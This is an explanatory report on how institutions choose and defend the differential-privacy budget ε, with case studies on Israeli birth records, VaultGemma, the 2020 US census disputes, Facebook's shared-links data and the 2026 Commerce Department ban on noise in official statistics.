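| Error in regression coefficients | 30 | 27.2 | 0.43 |
| Error in regression predictions | 5 g | 0.35 g | 0.04 |
| Rows with no similar real row | 5% | 3.9% | 0.01 |

The ratio test caused the most trouble. The stakeholders had set its limit at 2, but the noise could let a bad file pass. The designers proposed dropping the test, but the ministry's staff refused because data users needed it. So the designers lowered the limit until a file with a true ratio of 2 or more would pass at most 5% of the time. With Laplace noise of scale 0.257, the new limit is 2 + 0.257 × ln(2 × 0.05), or about 1.4.

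Once the tests were set, the designers looked for the smallest ε that would work. They experimented on public birth records from the United States, so the search used none of the Israeli budget. An ε of 1 or less gave inadequate quality. For the tests, they chose values totaling 0.99, the smallest that kept the noise small compared with the limits. For the model, they chose 4, the smallest value at which a generated file had at least a 10% chance of passing every test.

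If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, the software needs ten attempts on average, and adding up their privacy losses would give about 50. Hod and Canetti instead used a selection method that repeats the process until a file passes and publishes only that file and its results. The total privacy loss under this method is twice that of one attempt, or 2 × (4 + 0.99) = 9.98.

Hod and Canetti had also decided to cap the total ε at 10, which they describe as the middle of the range for earlier releases. This cap is the weakest part of the procedure because it reflects what other institutions have done, not how much harm a disclosure could cause. If everyone follows precedent, nobody needs to examine the risk. An ε of 9.98 allows an attacker's suspicion to rise from 1% to 99.5%, and for a mother who gave birth twice in 2014, ε doubles to almost 20. Hod and Canetti concede that the theoretical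 guarantee is very weak and rely on studies in which realistic attackers did much worse than the guarantee allows. They also kept the trained model secret.

Even so, a ceiling based on precedent is better than no ceiling, and the Census Bureau had none. Because of its ceiling, the ministry would have had to relax a test or publish less detail if the tests had required an ε of 15.

### What people choose when asked

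Zhu and Castro Fernandez (2023), in *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy*, tested whether people choose ε more consistently if they can see how it affects the individuals in a dataset. They devised a measure called relative disclosure risk, which estimates how far the published answer will be from the answer without a given person's record. For a simple count with Laplace noise, this estimate is the amount the person changes the count by, plus 1/ε. The measure is meaningful only for comparing people in the same dataset.

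In one example, one of three patients has a disease and an analyst asks how many have it. At ε = 1, the sick patient scores 2 and the others score 1, so the sick patient stands out. At ε = 0.1, the scores are 11 and 10. An official who wants the lowest score to be at least 90% of the highest would choose ε = 0.1.

The researchers recruited 100 people online, all with degrees and a background in computing or mathematics, and taught them the basics of differential privacy. The 56 who passed a quiz then played the role of an official choosing ε for two queries about a sample of people's incomes and education. They could pick any value from 0.5 to 5 in steps of 0.5. A control group of 29 saw the range of answers that each ε might produce. The other 27 also saw the range of relative disclosure risks.

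For both queries, 19 of those 27 chose 1.5 or 2, while the control group's choices varied much more. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.005). Participants who already knew about differential privacy behaved much like those who did not.

The participants' agreement does not show that they chose well. For one query, a simple count, an ε of 2 makes the lowest risk only a third of the highest, far below the 90% in the researchers' own example. The choices also depended on the type of chart. When another 20 participants saw the same risks as histograms, eight of them chose values between 3.5 and 4.5 for one query. The researchers suggest that a histogram makes most people look safe and draws attention away from the few at high risk. None of the participants was responsible for a real dataset, so the study is weak evidence of how an official under pressure from data users would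 choose.

Another drawback is that the method calculates risks from the confidential records, so an ε chosen using those risks can itself reveal something about the records. Zhu and Castro Fernandez offer a version that lets an official publish the chosen ε safely, but it uses extra privacy budget. The Israeli team avoided this problem by tuning on American data.

### Is choosing ε the real obstacle?

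Cyffers attributes the difficulty to privacy risk itself, not to differential privacy, and argues that people pay too much attention to the exact value of ε. Cyffers considers only its order of magnitude important, and gives more weight to what the budget covers and for how long. For example, Apple could cite an ε of 1 per item while its system allowed an ε of 16 per day.

The number of possible answers also changes what ε means. Suppose a phone reports one of 3,790 emoji, giving the true one with probability e^ε/(3,789 + e^ε) and otherwise a random wrong one. At ε = 1.1, a yes-or-no answer reported in the same way is true 75% of the time, but the reported emoji is wrong 99.92% of the time. For the emoji to be true 75% of the time, ε must be about 9.3. An ε above 9 can therefore leave real doubt about an answer chosen from thousands of options, but almost none about a yes-or-no answer.

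Cyffers warns that a target for ε encourages developers to change the accounting instead of improving the protection. They can train a model on public data without noise, add noise only when they fine-tune it on private data, and report a small ε even if some private records also appeared in the public data. They can also protect only the label in each record, such as whether a user clicked on an advert, and leave the user's other details out of the budget.

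The deployments above support much of this argument. The difference between what Apple's ε of 1 and Wikimedia's ε of 1 cover is far greater than the difference between an ε of 1 and an ε of 2. But the argument does not show how large a total is acceptable once everyone agrees on what to count, and the Israeli ministry still had to decide whether an ε of 10 was too much.

The rules of thumb for machine learning are loose, and few large models come close to the conservative ε of 1. Cyffers cites an image classifier that scored 39.2% at ε = 8 on a standard test where the best models without noise reach about 90%. If careful accounting gives a high ε, Cyffers advises developers to check first whether a tighter calculation would lower it, and then to try another algorithm. If neither helps, they can still use the noise but should not claim full protection. No choice of ε will solve the problem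 for tasks that aim to learn the very information that needs protecting, such as predicting which advert a person will click on.

VaultGemma, Google's one-billion-parameter model, has an ε of 2, which is small by these standards. But the guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly a page or two of text, rather than a person or a document. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy separately, so even a document that fits in one sequence could have an ε of 14. For a person whose details appear in 100 sequences, ε is 200.

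The noise seems to have worked in practice. Google prompted the model with 50-token extracts from about a million training samples and found no case where it reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately. Earlier Gemma models without noise all did so at a detectable rate.

VaultGemma's privacy came with a large loss of accuracy. It answered 11% of questions correctly on a trivia test, against 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without noise. Google compares VaultGemma's overall performance to that of models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also reports lower factual accuracy. VaultGemma's average score was 43% when writing about topics in AI and 40% on science topics, against 52% and 50% for Gemma 3 1B. Noise may not explain the whole gap, since VaultGemma also used an older training recipe.

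The model's δ deserves as much attention as its ε. Google's dataset of 13 trillion tokens would make about 12.7 billion sequences, and δ should be far below one divided by the number of sequences, which is about 0.00000000008. Google reports a δ slightly above that value. With a smaller δ, Google would have had to report an ε above 2 for the same training run.

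## What data users objected to and how institutions answered

In July 2018 the Census Bureau asked users of its statistics which data they needed and at what level of detail. Bouk and boyd point out in *Democracy's Data Infrastructure* that the Bureau did not mention it wanted the answers so it could change how it produced the data. A month later the Bureau's chief scientist, John Abowd, wrote on a government blog that the Bureau needed to move to "formal privacy", the family of methods that includes differential privacy. Many users replied to the July request that they needed all the data.

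Some of the anger came from learning that the published counts were not exact. *Differential Perspectives* (boyd and Sarathy, 2022), which drew on four years of fieldwork and 47 interviews, found that many users did not know the Bureau had been deliberately altering its data since 1990. Many states treated the counts as exact when they drew congressional districts. After the 2010 census, each of Alabama's seven districts had an official population of either 682,819 or 682,820, according to *Census TopDown* (Cohen, Duchin and colleagues, 2021). More than half of the states balance their congressional districts this closely, although no rule requires it. The census has never been that accurate. The Bureau estimates that in 2020 it undercounted Black residents by 3.3% and Hispanic residents by 5%.

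### Small places and small groups

The Census Bureau added a lot of noise to small counts in its early test files. The first demonstration file, from October 2019, had an ε of 4 for data about people. The National Academies' *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census* (2020), a record of a workshop on that file, reports that each block received 12% of this privacy budget and that half of that went to the main table of race, ethnicity and voting age. That leaves an ε of 0.24 for the table, which implies an average error of at least four people in every cell before any adjustment.

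The final settings were much more accurate. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023) tested these settings on 2010 data, using demonstration files from August 2021 and April 2023. The table compares the noise with other errors in a block's total population. Half of all populated blocks have 23 people or fewer.

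| Source of error | Average error per block (people) |
|---|---|
| People the census missed or counted wrongly | 5.5 |
| Other mistakes, such as placing a home in the wrong block | 1.5 |
| Noise, before post-processing | 39.1 |
| Noise, after post-processing | 4.9 |
| Swapping, the method used in 2010 | 0 |

The problem shrinks quickly as places get larger. Cianfarani and Cohen (2024) report in *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* an error of about 25% of the population for urban blocks, but only 0.31% for counties of fewer than 1,000 people.

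Noise distorts rates for small populations more than it distorts the counts, because it changes the number that a researcher divides by. If 4 people die in a group of 40, the death rate is 10%, but it appears to be 13% if the published population is 30, and above 100% if it is 3. The demographers Hauer and Santos-Lozada warned in 2021 that the noise would distort Covid-19 rates, and in 2022 Mueller and Santos-Lozada reported large errors in rural areas.

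Swapping probably had a similar effect on rural statistics, but nobody outside the Bureau could see it. In *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census*, Ballesteros, Dwork and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the swapping method from public documents and ran it on synthetic 2010 records, exchanging 2% or 10% of households. They too found large errors in rural areas. Their version is an approximation because the Bureau has never released the real one.

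### Errors that do not average out

When a map drawer adds many small areas together, random errors partly cancel, but systematic errors can accumulate. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) looked for systematic errors in the two demonstration files of April 2021, which had ε values of 4.5 and 12.2. It compared the files' populations for voting precincts in eight states with the official 2010 counts. Racially mixed precincts tended to lose people compared with precincts where nearly everyone was of one race. Moderately Democratic precincts also lost people on average.

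These errors were typically 5 to 15 people per precinct but could add up. Across 70 congressional districts, the population changed by an average of 308 people at ε = 12.2. In two districts in and around Philadelphia, it changed by 2,151. Kenny and colleagues suspected that the Bureau's accuracy target partly caused the errors, because it protected the count of the largest racial group in each area and mixed areas have no dominant group.

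When the researchers repeated the analysis on the final file, with ε = 19.61, the district errors shrank almost tenfold, and the largest fell from about 2,160 people to 319. The bias in precincts fell by only about half, and the researchers doubted that any increase in ε would remove it.

The 2023 evaluation compared two runs of the Bureau's software on the same 2010 data, each with fresh noise, so purely random errors would have been unrelated between the runs. The errors were unrelated for census tracts, but for voting precincts their correlation was 0.60. If each precinct's error is a fixed part plus a random part, the fixed part accounts for about 60% of the variance. (Kenny and colleagues square the correlation, which gives a lower share.) The software measures each tract directly but has no separate measurement for precincts, which map drawers have to assemble from smaller pieces.

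### Impossible figures and late files

Post-processing causes this bias, but without it the Bureau would have had to publish negative populations, and totals by age that differ from totals by race. If the errors before post-processing follow a bell curve with the average size in the table above, a block of 23 people would get a negative population about a third of the time.

According to boyd and Sarathy, the Bureau made its software produce records of whole, imaginary people mainly because its other programs needed data in that form and there was no time to rewrite them. Officials also expected lawyers and judges to object to negative population counts. Some inconsistencies remained because the software processed people and homes separately and did not link the two files.

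Users also complained about timing. The Bureau fixed the settings in June 2021 but did not release a demonstration file with those settings until 12 August, so nobody outside the Bureau could test the final version before it was adopted.

### Could states still draw equal districts?

The most serious objection was that noise would make it impossible to draw fair districts. Courts require districts to have nearly equal populations. For state legislatures, they normally accept a gap of up to 10% between the largest and smallest districts, so each district can differ from the average by up to roughly 5%.

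Kenny and colleagues tested this in 2021 by having a computer draw thousands of realistic maps from the noisy data and checking each map against the official 2010 counts. They drew 10,000 maps of Pennsylvania's congressional districts from the ε = 12.2 file, keeping each district's population within 0.1% of the average. By the official counts, 9,915 broke that limit. They concluded that the noise made it impossible to follow the equal-population rule as courts then interpreted it.

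The Pennsylvania result is less serious than it sounds. A 0.1% limit allows a difference of about 700 people, and many of the computer-generated maps were close to that limit, so a modest error could push them over. With the final settings, the largest error in any existing district the researchers studied was less than half of that difference. In their simulations of Louisiana's state senate, maps drawn to strict limits still failed often, but most maps drawn to a 5% limit passed.

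Cohen and colleagues had already reached a more reassuring conclusion. They reconstructed individual records for Texas from the 2010 tables instead of using a demonstration file, then ran the Bureau's published software and a simplified version of their own on those records. The errors in district populations were tolerable. They also checked the statistical test that lawyers use to show that voters of different races prefer different candidates. The noise seemed to weaken the evidence, but this weakening nearly vanished when they left out tiny precincts or gave more weight to precincts with more votes, which analysts should do anyway.

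Cianfarani and Cohen later applied the method Kenny and colleagues had used for Louisiana to 93 state legislative chambers, using the final-settings file. In half of the chambers, at least 40% of maps drawn to a 5% limit exceeded it by the official counts. Map drawers can easily reduce this risk by leaving a small margin. When the computer drew maps to a limit of 4.5%, the failures disappeared in more than half of the chambers, and at 4% they disappeared in 90% of them.

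Race is harder to correct for, because a small error can decide whether a district counts as majority-minority, meaning that a minority makes up more than half of it. Kenny and colleagues predicted each voter's race from names and local census data, then simulated 10,000 maps for a school board in East Ramapo, New York. Of the 6,774 maps that had two majority-minority districts in the 2010 data, 56% appeared to have only one in the ε = 12.2 file.

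Cianfarani and Cohen found errors in the opposite direction. In 9% of their maps for Georgia's lower house, the noisy and official data gave different numbers of majority-Black districts, and the official number was almost always the lower one. The share rose to 66% when the software searched for maps with as many such districts as possible, as lawyers often do. Such a search produces many districts just over 50%, some of which pass that mark only because of noise.

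### Alabama's lawsuit

In 2021 Alabama sued the Department of Commerce, the Bureau's parent department, to stop it from using the new system for the redistricting data. The state argued that "intentionally flawed data" would make it harder to draw districts of equal population and protect minority voters. The suit also challenged the census schedule, as several others did.

Abowd defended the system in a sworn declaration, which The Census Project summarises in *Census Bureau Lead Researcher Tells Court Importance of Protecting Data*. He argued that the census depends in practice on people's willingness to answer, even though the law requires them to, and that they answer because they trust the Bureau to keep their information confidential. He said swapping had seemed sufficient in 2000 and 2010 but advances in technology had weakened it, and he cited the Bureau's simulated attack on the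 2010 tables as evidence.

The court ruled for the government on procedural grounds and did not decide whether the noise was acceptable. The case was dismissed in September 2021.

It also left open whether districts must be equal according to the Bureau's confidential records or its published figures. If the confidential records are the standard, noise can turn a legal map into an illegal one without anybody knowing, which cannot happen if the published figures are. Cianfarani and Cohen favour the published figures, partly because nobody could enforce a rule based on secret data. They conclude that Alabama's claim lacks support for state legislatures even if the confidential records are the standard, since a small margin solves most of the problem. They did not test congressional districts, where states aim for differences of a single person and so have no room for a margin.

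### What the Bureau changed

The Bureau began by publishing its software, believing this would inform and empower users. The software helped specialists such as Cohen and colleagues. According to boyd and Sarathy, most users wanted to see how the noise would affect figures they already knew, rather than code.

The demonstration files let users measure exactly how far the noise moved each block's total population, because swapping had left those totals unchanged. Users could not measure the noise in race counts this way, because the 2010 tables already contained errors from swapping. A difference between those tables and the demonstration files might come from either method.

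At the December 2019 workshop, users reported poor accuracy for small areas and some population groups, and bias from post-processing. The Bureau found the reports useful and devoted almost all its technical work over the next two years to reducing the harm from post-processing. Many participants did not find the event productive. Dozens told one of the two researchers afterwards that they felt angry or distrustful.

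The accuracy targets and the larger budget resolved most of the complaint about districts and towns, but did little for blocks, whose share of the budget the Bureau cut, or for precincts. With the larger budget, critics could also say that ε was too high for the privacy guarantee to be worth having, as one of Alabama's paid experts did in the press.

Researchers who wanted to correct for the noise asked instead for the noisy counts before post-processing. The Bureau publishes how much random noise it adds, so an analyst can allow for it, but the effect of post-processing is much harder to calculate. Dwork and two colleagues asked the Bureau to release the noisy counts with the redistricting data in 2021. Some lawyers feared that a second set of population figures, some of them negative, would cause confusion in court. There was also a technical difficulty, because the files included detailed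 counts that the Bureau had never meant to publish and that might reveal, for example, the racial make-up of a particular prison or dormitory.

The Bureau at first refused to release the noisy counts behind the August 2021 demonstration file, and it deleted them. In April 2023 it released a set from a new run on 2010 data, which made the 2023 evaluation possible. Kenny and colleagues found the raw counts too noisy to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people, whose totals combine many separately noised categories. But the errors average zero and cancel out over thousands of areas, so the researchers could use the counts to estimate the average bias that post-processing and swapping had introduced. The Bureau had addressed the researchers' complaint two years late, and the release did not help planners who need a reliable count for a single small town.

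The Bureau also worked with PRB, a population research organisation, on short guides for users. PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census* introduces a list of dos and don'ts for the redistricting data and explains that the older methods produced false figures too. In 2010, for example, the Bureau swapped the data of a white couple living on Liberty Island, New York, with those of an Asian household. Guides like these can help people use the figures sensibly, but they cannot restore the belief that the figures are exact.

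### Facebook's data on shared links

Academics who study social media had a similar dispute with Facebook. In February 2020, Social Science One, a programme that gives outside researchers access to company data, released a Facebook dataset covering about 38 million web links that people had shared between January 2017 and July 2019. For each link, it gave the number of users who had viewed, clicked or shared it, by month, country, age and gender. *Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set* (Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues, 2020) describes the dataset's privacy guarantee as "action-level", meaning it covers a single action by a user, not everything the user did.

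The programme's founders, King and Persily, had thought they could do without noise if they published totals for each link, vetted the researchers and audited their work. They accepted noise after more than a year of discussion, to comply with Facebook's interpretation of privacy law. The privacy tools then took longer to build than they had expected.

Social Science One warned that ordinary statistical methods could give wrong answers on the noisy data, including effects that were too small, too large or in the wrong direction. In the simplest case, a researcher tests whether people who see more of one thing also do more of another. Noise in the first measurement makes the estimated effect too small, and if the noise varies as much as the true values do, the estimate will be half the real size.

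Because Facebook disclosed how much noise it had added, analysts could correct for this bias. In the example, they would double the estimate. *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* (Evans and King, 2022) provides corrections for more complicated analyses. The corrections remove the bias but not the uncertainty, so a weak effect may still be impossible to detect.

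Facebook also left out links with fewer than about 100 public shares, to avoid exposing private material such as family photo albums. This privacy measure did more damage than the other to at least one important statistic. In *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021) compared the dataset with a representative panel of American desktop users for December 2018. Fake news received 10% of clicks in Facebook's data but 2.5% in the panel.

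The researchers tested whether the cutoff was responsible by looking up the panel's links in Facebook's dataset. The dataset contained 84% of the panel's fake-news links but only 23% of its links that were not news, because people share fake news publicly more often. When the researchers excluded panel links missing from Facebook's data, the fake-news share rose from 2.5% to 7%. The cutoff therefore explains more than half of the gap. The noise is an unlikely cause because it does not bias large totals.

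Allen and colleagues warned against using the data to compare fake news between countries, because a link is more likely to reach the 100-share cutoff in a large country such as India. They recommended dropping the cutoff and relying on noise alone, or at least naming the website for rarely shared links. Facebook and Social Science One expanded the dataset from 544 million figures in an early version to more than 40 trillion by 2022, but more data cannot correct the bias from leaving links out.

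### Why more explanation did not settle the census dispute

The Bureau responded to criticism with blogs, newsletters, webinars and meetings, but hostility grew. boyd and Sarathy argue that this happened because the two sides had different ideas of what a census figure is. Bureau scientists regarded the confidential records as the best available truth and the published tables as an altered version of them, while most users regarded the published tables as the truth. When the Bureau defended the noise by pointing out the flaws of swapping, users took this to mean that it had long asked them to trust faulty data, and many felt tricked.

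In boyd and Sarathy's view, the Bureau made this worse by trying to preserve the appearance of a simple count. It insisted that the published data describe whole, imaginary people, so it had to post-process the noisy counts. This introduced bias and prevented privacy experts from checking the system. Experts who might have defended the system in public would not endorse it without that check. A group of them filed a brief in the Alabama case that supported differential privacy in principle but did not defend how the Bureau had applied it. boyd and Sarathy conclude that neither technical discussion nor better communication is likely to end the dispute until people accept that census data always contain uncertainty.

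Ballesteros and colleagues found that swapping and the new noise bias a common voting-rights statistic on race in opposite directions. A user who treats the 2010 figures as exact could therefore blame the noise for an error that swapping caused in those figures.

The account is less convincing for total population. In a published reply, *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2022) point out that swapping exchanged only households with the same number of adults and children, so the 2010 population of every block exactly matched the Bureau's confidential records. Map drawers were right to trust that swapping had left those totals unchanged, and they lost that exactness under the new system. The researchers were defending their own work, but the Bureau's documentation confirms the point about swapping.

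They also disagreed with the Bureau's supporters about what counts as a privacy violation. When they predicted the race of North Carolina voters from surnames alone, they were wrong 41% of the time. Adding the noisy census data reduced the error rate to 15.5%. Several leading privacy researchers answered that such predictions do not violate anyone's privacy, for the same reason that a study of smoking does not violate Alice's. Better information about the noise would not resolve this dispute, because both sides accept the numbers but disagree about what the Bureau should protect.

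Technical information did, however, change minds about the size of the errors. The Bureau revised its settings after users sent in their analyses, and Kenny and colleagues called the process exemplary. After getting the noisy counts in 2023, the same research group that had warned of "profound effects" on redistricting found that the noise was about as accurate as swapping and generally no worse than other census errors, except in small places. The political dispute continued, with further lawsuits and, in 2026, a ban on the noise.

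## The 2026 US order banning noise in official statistics

On 4 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned added noise from the Bureau's statistics. The order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (Department Administrative Order 216-26), took effect the same day. It also covers the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the national figures for economic output. The order prohibits noise of any size and sets no minimum or maximum for ε.

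### What the order bans and allows

The order's preferred method is coarsening, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding a count, grouping ages into ranges, or giving a figure for a county instead of a town. As a last resort, the agencies may suppress a figure, which means withholding it altogether, but only if the law prohibits coarsening or if coarsening would badly damage the product's accuracy or usefulness. They may not use noise infusion, the order's term for adding random values to data, in any product. Any law that conflicts with the order takes precedence, so the Bureau still may not publish anything that identifies a person or business.

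The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* counts record swapping and synthetic data as noise, although exchanging two households' records does not obviously fit the order's definition. The order therefore rules out swapping, the Bureau's main method of protecting confidentiality from 1990 to 2010, as well as the method it used in 2020. According to *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026), Bureau leaders said at a statistics conference on 2 August that staff may still use synthetic data to fill in missing answers or model small areas, but not as the final protection for a published product.

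The Bureau can still use one random method, probabilistic rounding, if a policy committee approves it for each product. For example, a count of 7 might have a 60% chance of becoming 5 and a 40% chance of becoming 10, so that the average stays at 7. The Bureau classes this as coarsening, although it adds random error as noise does. It has ruled the method out for the 2030 census.

The ban applies only to new products that the agencies publish. Outside researchers who use confidential data in the Bureau's secure research centres may still add noise to their results. Bureau staff may also do so in journal articles and conference papers, as long as they include a disclaimer that the views are their own. The Bureau can keep using internal files that already contain noise, as long as it adds no more. The table shows its plans as of August 2026.

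| Product | Plan |
|---|---|
| 2020 census | No change to published files |
| 2030 census | Demonstration file in mid-to-late 2027, public feedback, decisions in 2028 |
| American Community Survey | Gradual change, with the first fully compliant five-year file in 2029 |
| County Business Patterns | Bureau is looking for a replacement for noise |
| Most economic indicators | No change, because they already use suppression |
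| Quarterly Financial Report | Return to suppression |
| Job and commuting statistics built from state records | Noise continues until states revise their data-sharing agreements |

At the August conference, the Bureau's leaders said the order would not end any product. Two days later, according to the District of Columbia Sociological Society, the Bureau announced an indefinite delay in releasing data from the American Community Survey, its large yearly survey of income, housing, education and other subjects. The Association of Public Data Users, in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), attributes the delay to the order.

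### How the ban came about

In 2025 the Census Bureau was still planning to use noise. A working group compared ten methods for the 2030 census, including suppression, rounding and three kinds of swapping. According to the Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*, the group agreed that noise with a formal privacy guarantee was the best way to protect total population counts.

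By then, opponents outside the Bureau were trying to stop it. In August 2025 the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by Russell Vought, the White House budget director, published an argument against differential privacy. Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census* quotes the Center's complaint that even if the census asked about citizenship, the noise would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals". The Center also argued that counting noncitizens takes political power away from conservative areas.

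In September 2025 two Republican groups in Florida and their presidents sued the Commerce Department, with help from America First Legal, a law group co-founded by White House aide Stephen Miller. They challenged differential privacy and the Census Bureau's estimates for dormitories and nursing homes that had not reported how many people lived there. They said the two methods had deprived Florida of two seats in the House of Representatives. They wanted a new 2020 census report without either method and a ban on both in the 2030 census.

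The Department of Commerce opposed the suit. Its *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) pointed out that the state totals, which determine House seats, contained no noise. The Bureau had published those totals in April 2021, before it chose its noise settings in June. The brief also called public trust in confidentiality essential to a successful census, and said noise let the Bureau publish figures for smaller areas without exposing people's data. Six months later, the department banned noise in official statistics. A legal brief defending a past census does not commit the department to the same method for the next one, but the two documents are hard to reconcile, and the order contains no attempt to do so.

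A three-judge panel of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed the suit, *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Secretary of Commerce*, on 3 February 2026. The four-year time limit had expired on 12 August 2025 at the latest, 34 days before the plaintiffs filed. They sued again without the claims about differential privacy, challenging only the Bureau's estimates for people it had failed to count. In July the court dismissed that version for good, because the plaintiffs had not shown an injury they could sue over and were still too late.

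The plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court, and in October the Department of Justice asked the justices to uphold the dismissal in its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*. The Court scheduled the case for discussion on 13 November, and its docket for *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026) listed no decision by 28 November. The appeal does not concern noise, and the Florida suit, like Alabama's earlier case, has produced no ruling on whether noise is lawful.

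### The case for the ban

Coarsening removes detail but leaves a figure correct. If a county has 212 residents, its population might be published as "200 to 249", and a planner can see exactly how much detail is missing. A noisy count of 207 looks precise but is wrong, and the planner cannot tell how far off that particular count is. Post-processing also adds bias. Bureau leaders made a version of this argument in August, when they described coarsening and suppression as more visible to users. The acting director, George Cook, described the order as a blunt statement that the Bureau will "disseminate more or less what it's collected".

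The Department also argues that noise has undermined confidence in its statistics. In a statement quoted in Connecticut Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), its spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, blamed "indiscriminate use of noise infusion", even where no law required it. Confidentiality laws differ between products, and the order requires a separate legal review of each product. If the Bureau was adding noise to figures that no law protects, it was making them less accurate needlessly. But Eichamer gave no examples when a reporter asked for them.

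Another argument is about who should choose the balance between accuracy and privacy. Hart, who heads the Data Foundation, a non-profit that works on government data, told the conference that Bureau staff had long presented the choice of ε as technical when it was a policy decision about acceptable risk. On this view, a cabinet secretary has a better claim to decide than a committee of statisticians and managers. The criticism is only partly fair, because the Bureau had given the decision to a policy committee and the 2025 court brief calls it a policy decision. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* accepts that the order reflects a legitimate kind of choice, but warns that a policy can require more than the available methods can deliver.

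### The case against it

In *An American privacy emergency*, a post co-signed by other leading researchers, Dwork (2026) argues that coarsening and suppression cannot deliver what the order demands. Dwork argues that statisticians invented noise methods because these older methods worked for national totals but failed for detailed figures about small places or narrow industries. Without noise, Dwork expects less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both.

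Desfontaines makes the same prediction in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* and disputes that the Bureau put privacy ahead of usefulness. After simulating an attack on the 2010 tables, the Bureau compared several methods that would stop such an attack and picked differential privacy because it kept the statistics most useful. If that is right, every permitted alternative is worse for data users at the same level of protection.

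The best figure for the size of the loss comes from Lars Vilhuber, an economist who helped create the Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which cover local employment. The designers simulated a version that used suppression instead of noise, and he told Talking Points Memo that about 10% of the published data would have remained. He was recalling an old test of one unusually detailed product, so the figure is weak evidence about the census. The indicators are also among the statistics that can keep their noise until the states revise their agreements.

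John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, expects coarsening to remove so much detail from the 2030 census that most map drawers would find the redistricting data unusable. Abowd led work on the system that the order abolishes and has an interest in defending it. But Michael Hawes, who chaired the Bureau's August session, also told the audience that consequences were "unavoidable".

### How coarse totals give a business away

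Dwork's post illustrates the danger with an example that extends one by Nathan Goldschlag. The example uses County Business Patterns, the Bureau's statistics on employers by place and industry. In it, a county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The employee numbers below are invented.

| | Brewery | Bottling company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
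| North Bend | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| South Bend | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| County | 23 | 27 | 50 |

The Bureau may not reveal any single business's figure, so it publishes only totals that combine two businesses: 20 employees in North Bend, 30 in South Bend, 23 in brewing and 27 in bottling. The owner of the South Bend brewery can already subtract their own 9 employees from 23 and learn that the North Bend brewery employs 14. A reader who owns none of the businesses can learn from the four totals only that the North Bend brewery has between 0 and 20 employees.

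Now suppose the Bureau also publishes a total of 35 employees for publicly owned businesses, which are the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottling company. A reader can add this to the North Bend total to get 55, which counts the North Bend brewery twice and each bottling company once. Subtracting the bottling total of 27 leaves 28, which is twice the brewery's figure, so the brewery has 14 employees. The other three figures follow by subtraction.

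If the Bureau suppressed the total of 35, it would also have to suppress the total of 15 for the two privately owned businesses, because subtracting 15 from the county's total of 50 gives 35. Rounding would work better here. If the Bureau rounded all five totals to the nearest ten, with 35 becoming 40, the brewery could have anywhere from 8 to 21 employees, and someone thinking of opening a brewery would still have a rough idea of the market.

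The example shows that a total can be safe to publish alone but unsafe beside others, as with the two professors' exact counts of freshmen. It does not prove that coarsening always fails. With four businesses, a statistician can check every combination by hand, but nobody can do that for the billions of figures from a census. Differential privacy's composition rule limits the combined privacy loss from noisy releases, but coarsening has no equivalent rule. According to Hart, the Bureau has yet to say what method will replace this accounting.

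### Accuracy, visibility or politics?

Noise did reduce accuracy for small places and racially mixed areas, which explains why many users complained, but it does not explain a total ban well. Coarsening and suppression also do most harm to small places and small groups, and the order bans harmless amounts of noise in national totals as well as damaging amounts in village figures. The timing also fits poorly, because the outcry over accuracy was loudest between 2019 and 2021, and some of the most prominent critics had softened their view by 2023.

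The ban makes more sense if "accuracy" means that the Bureau must never knowingly publish an altered figure. This standard is coherent, and it would justify banning swapping too, but it can leave users with less information. Someone who needs the number of young children in a small town may be better served by a count for the town that is off by three than by an exact count for the whole county.

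Desfontaines thinks the visibility of the errors explains much of the anger. The 2020 figures were less accurate than those from 2010, but their errors were also much more transparent, and users could no longer ignore them. Users' long acceptance of swapping supports this. The Department's complaint that noise "cast doubt" on its products' integrity is also about how people see the figures. However, visibility cannot explain all of the anger, because swapping had left block populations unaltered. The Department also did not go back to hidden noise, which would have been the easy way to remove the doubts.

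The evidence of political aims is stronger in how the decision was made than in what it was meant to achieve. The order overrode the Bureau's experts and took effect without public comment. Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) reports no known precedent. Dwork believes that the Department skipped legally required steps, although The Census Project's *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (2026) notes that such internal orders do not normally need notice and comment. The ban also came within a year of the Center for Renewing America's paper and the Florida lawsuit, and gave the plaintiffs much of what they wanted for 2030.

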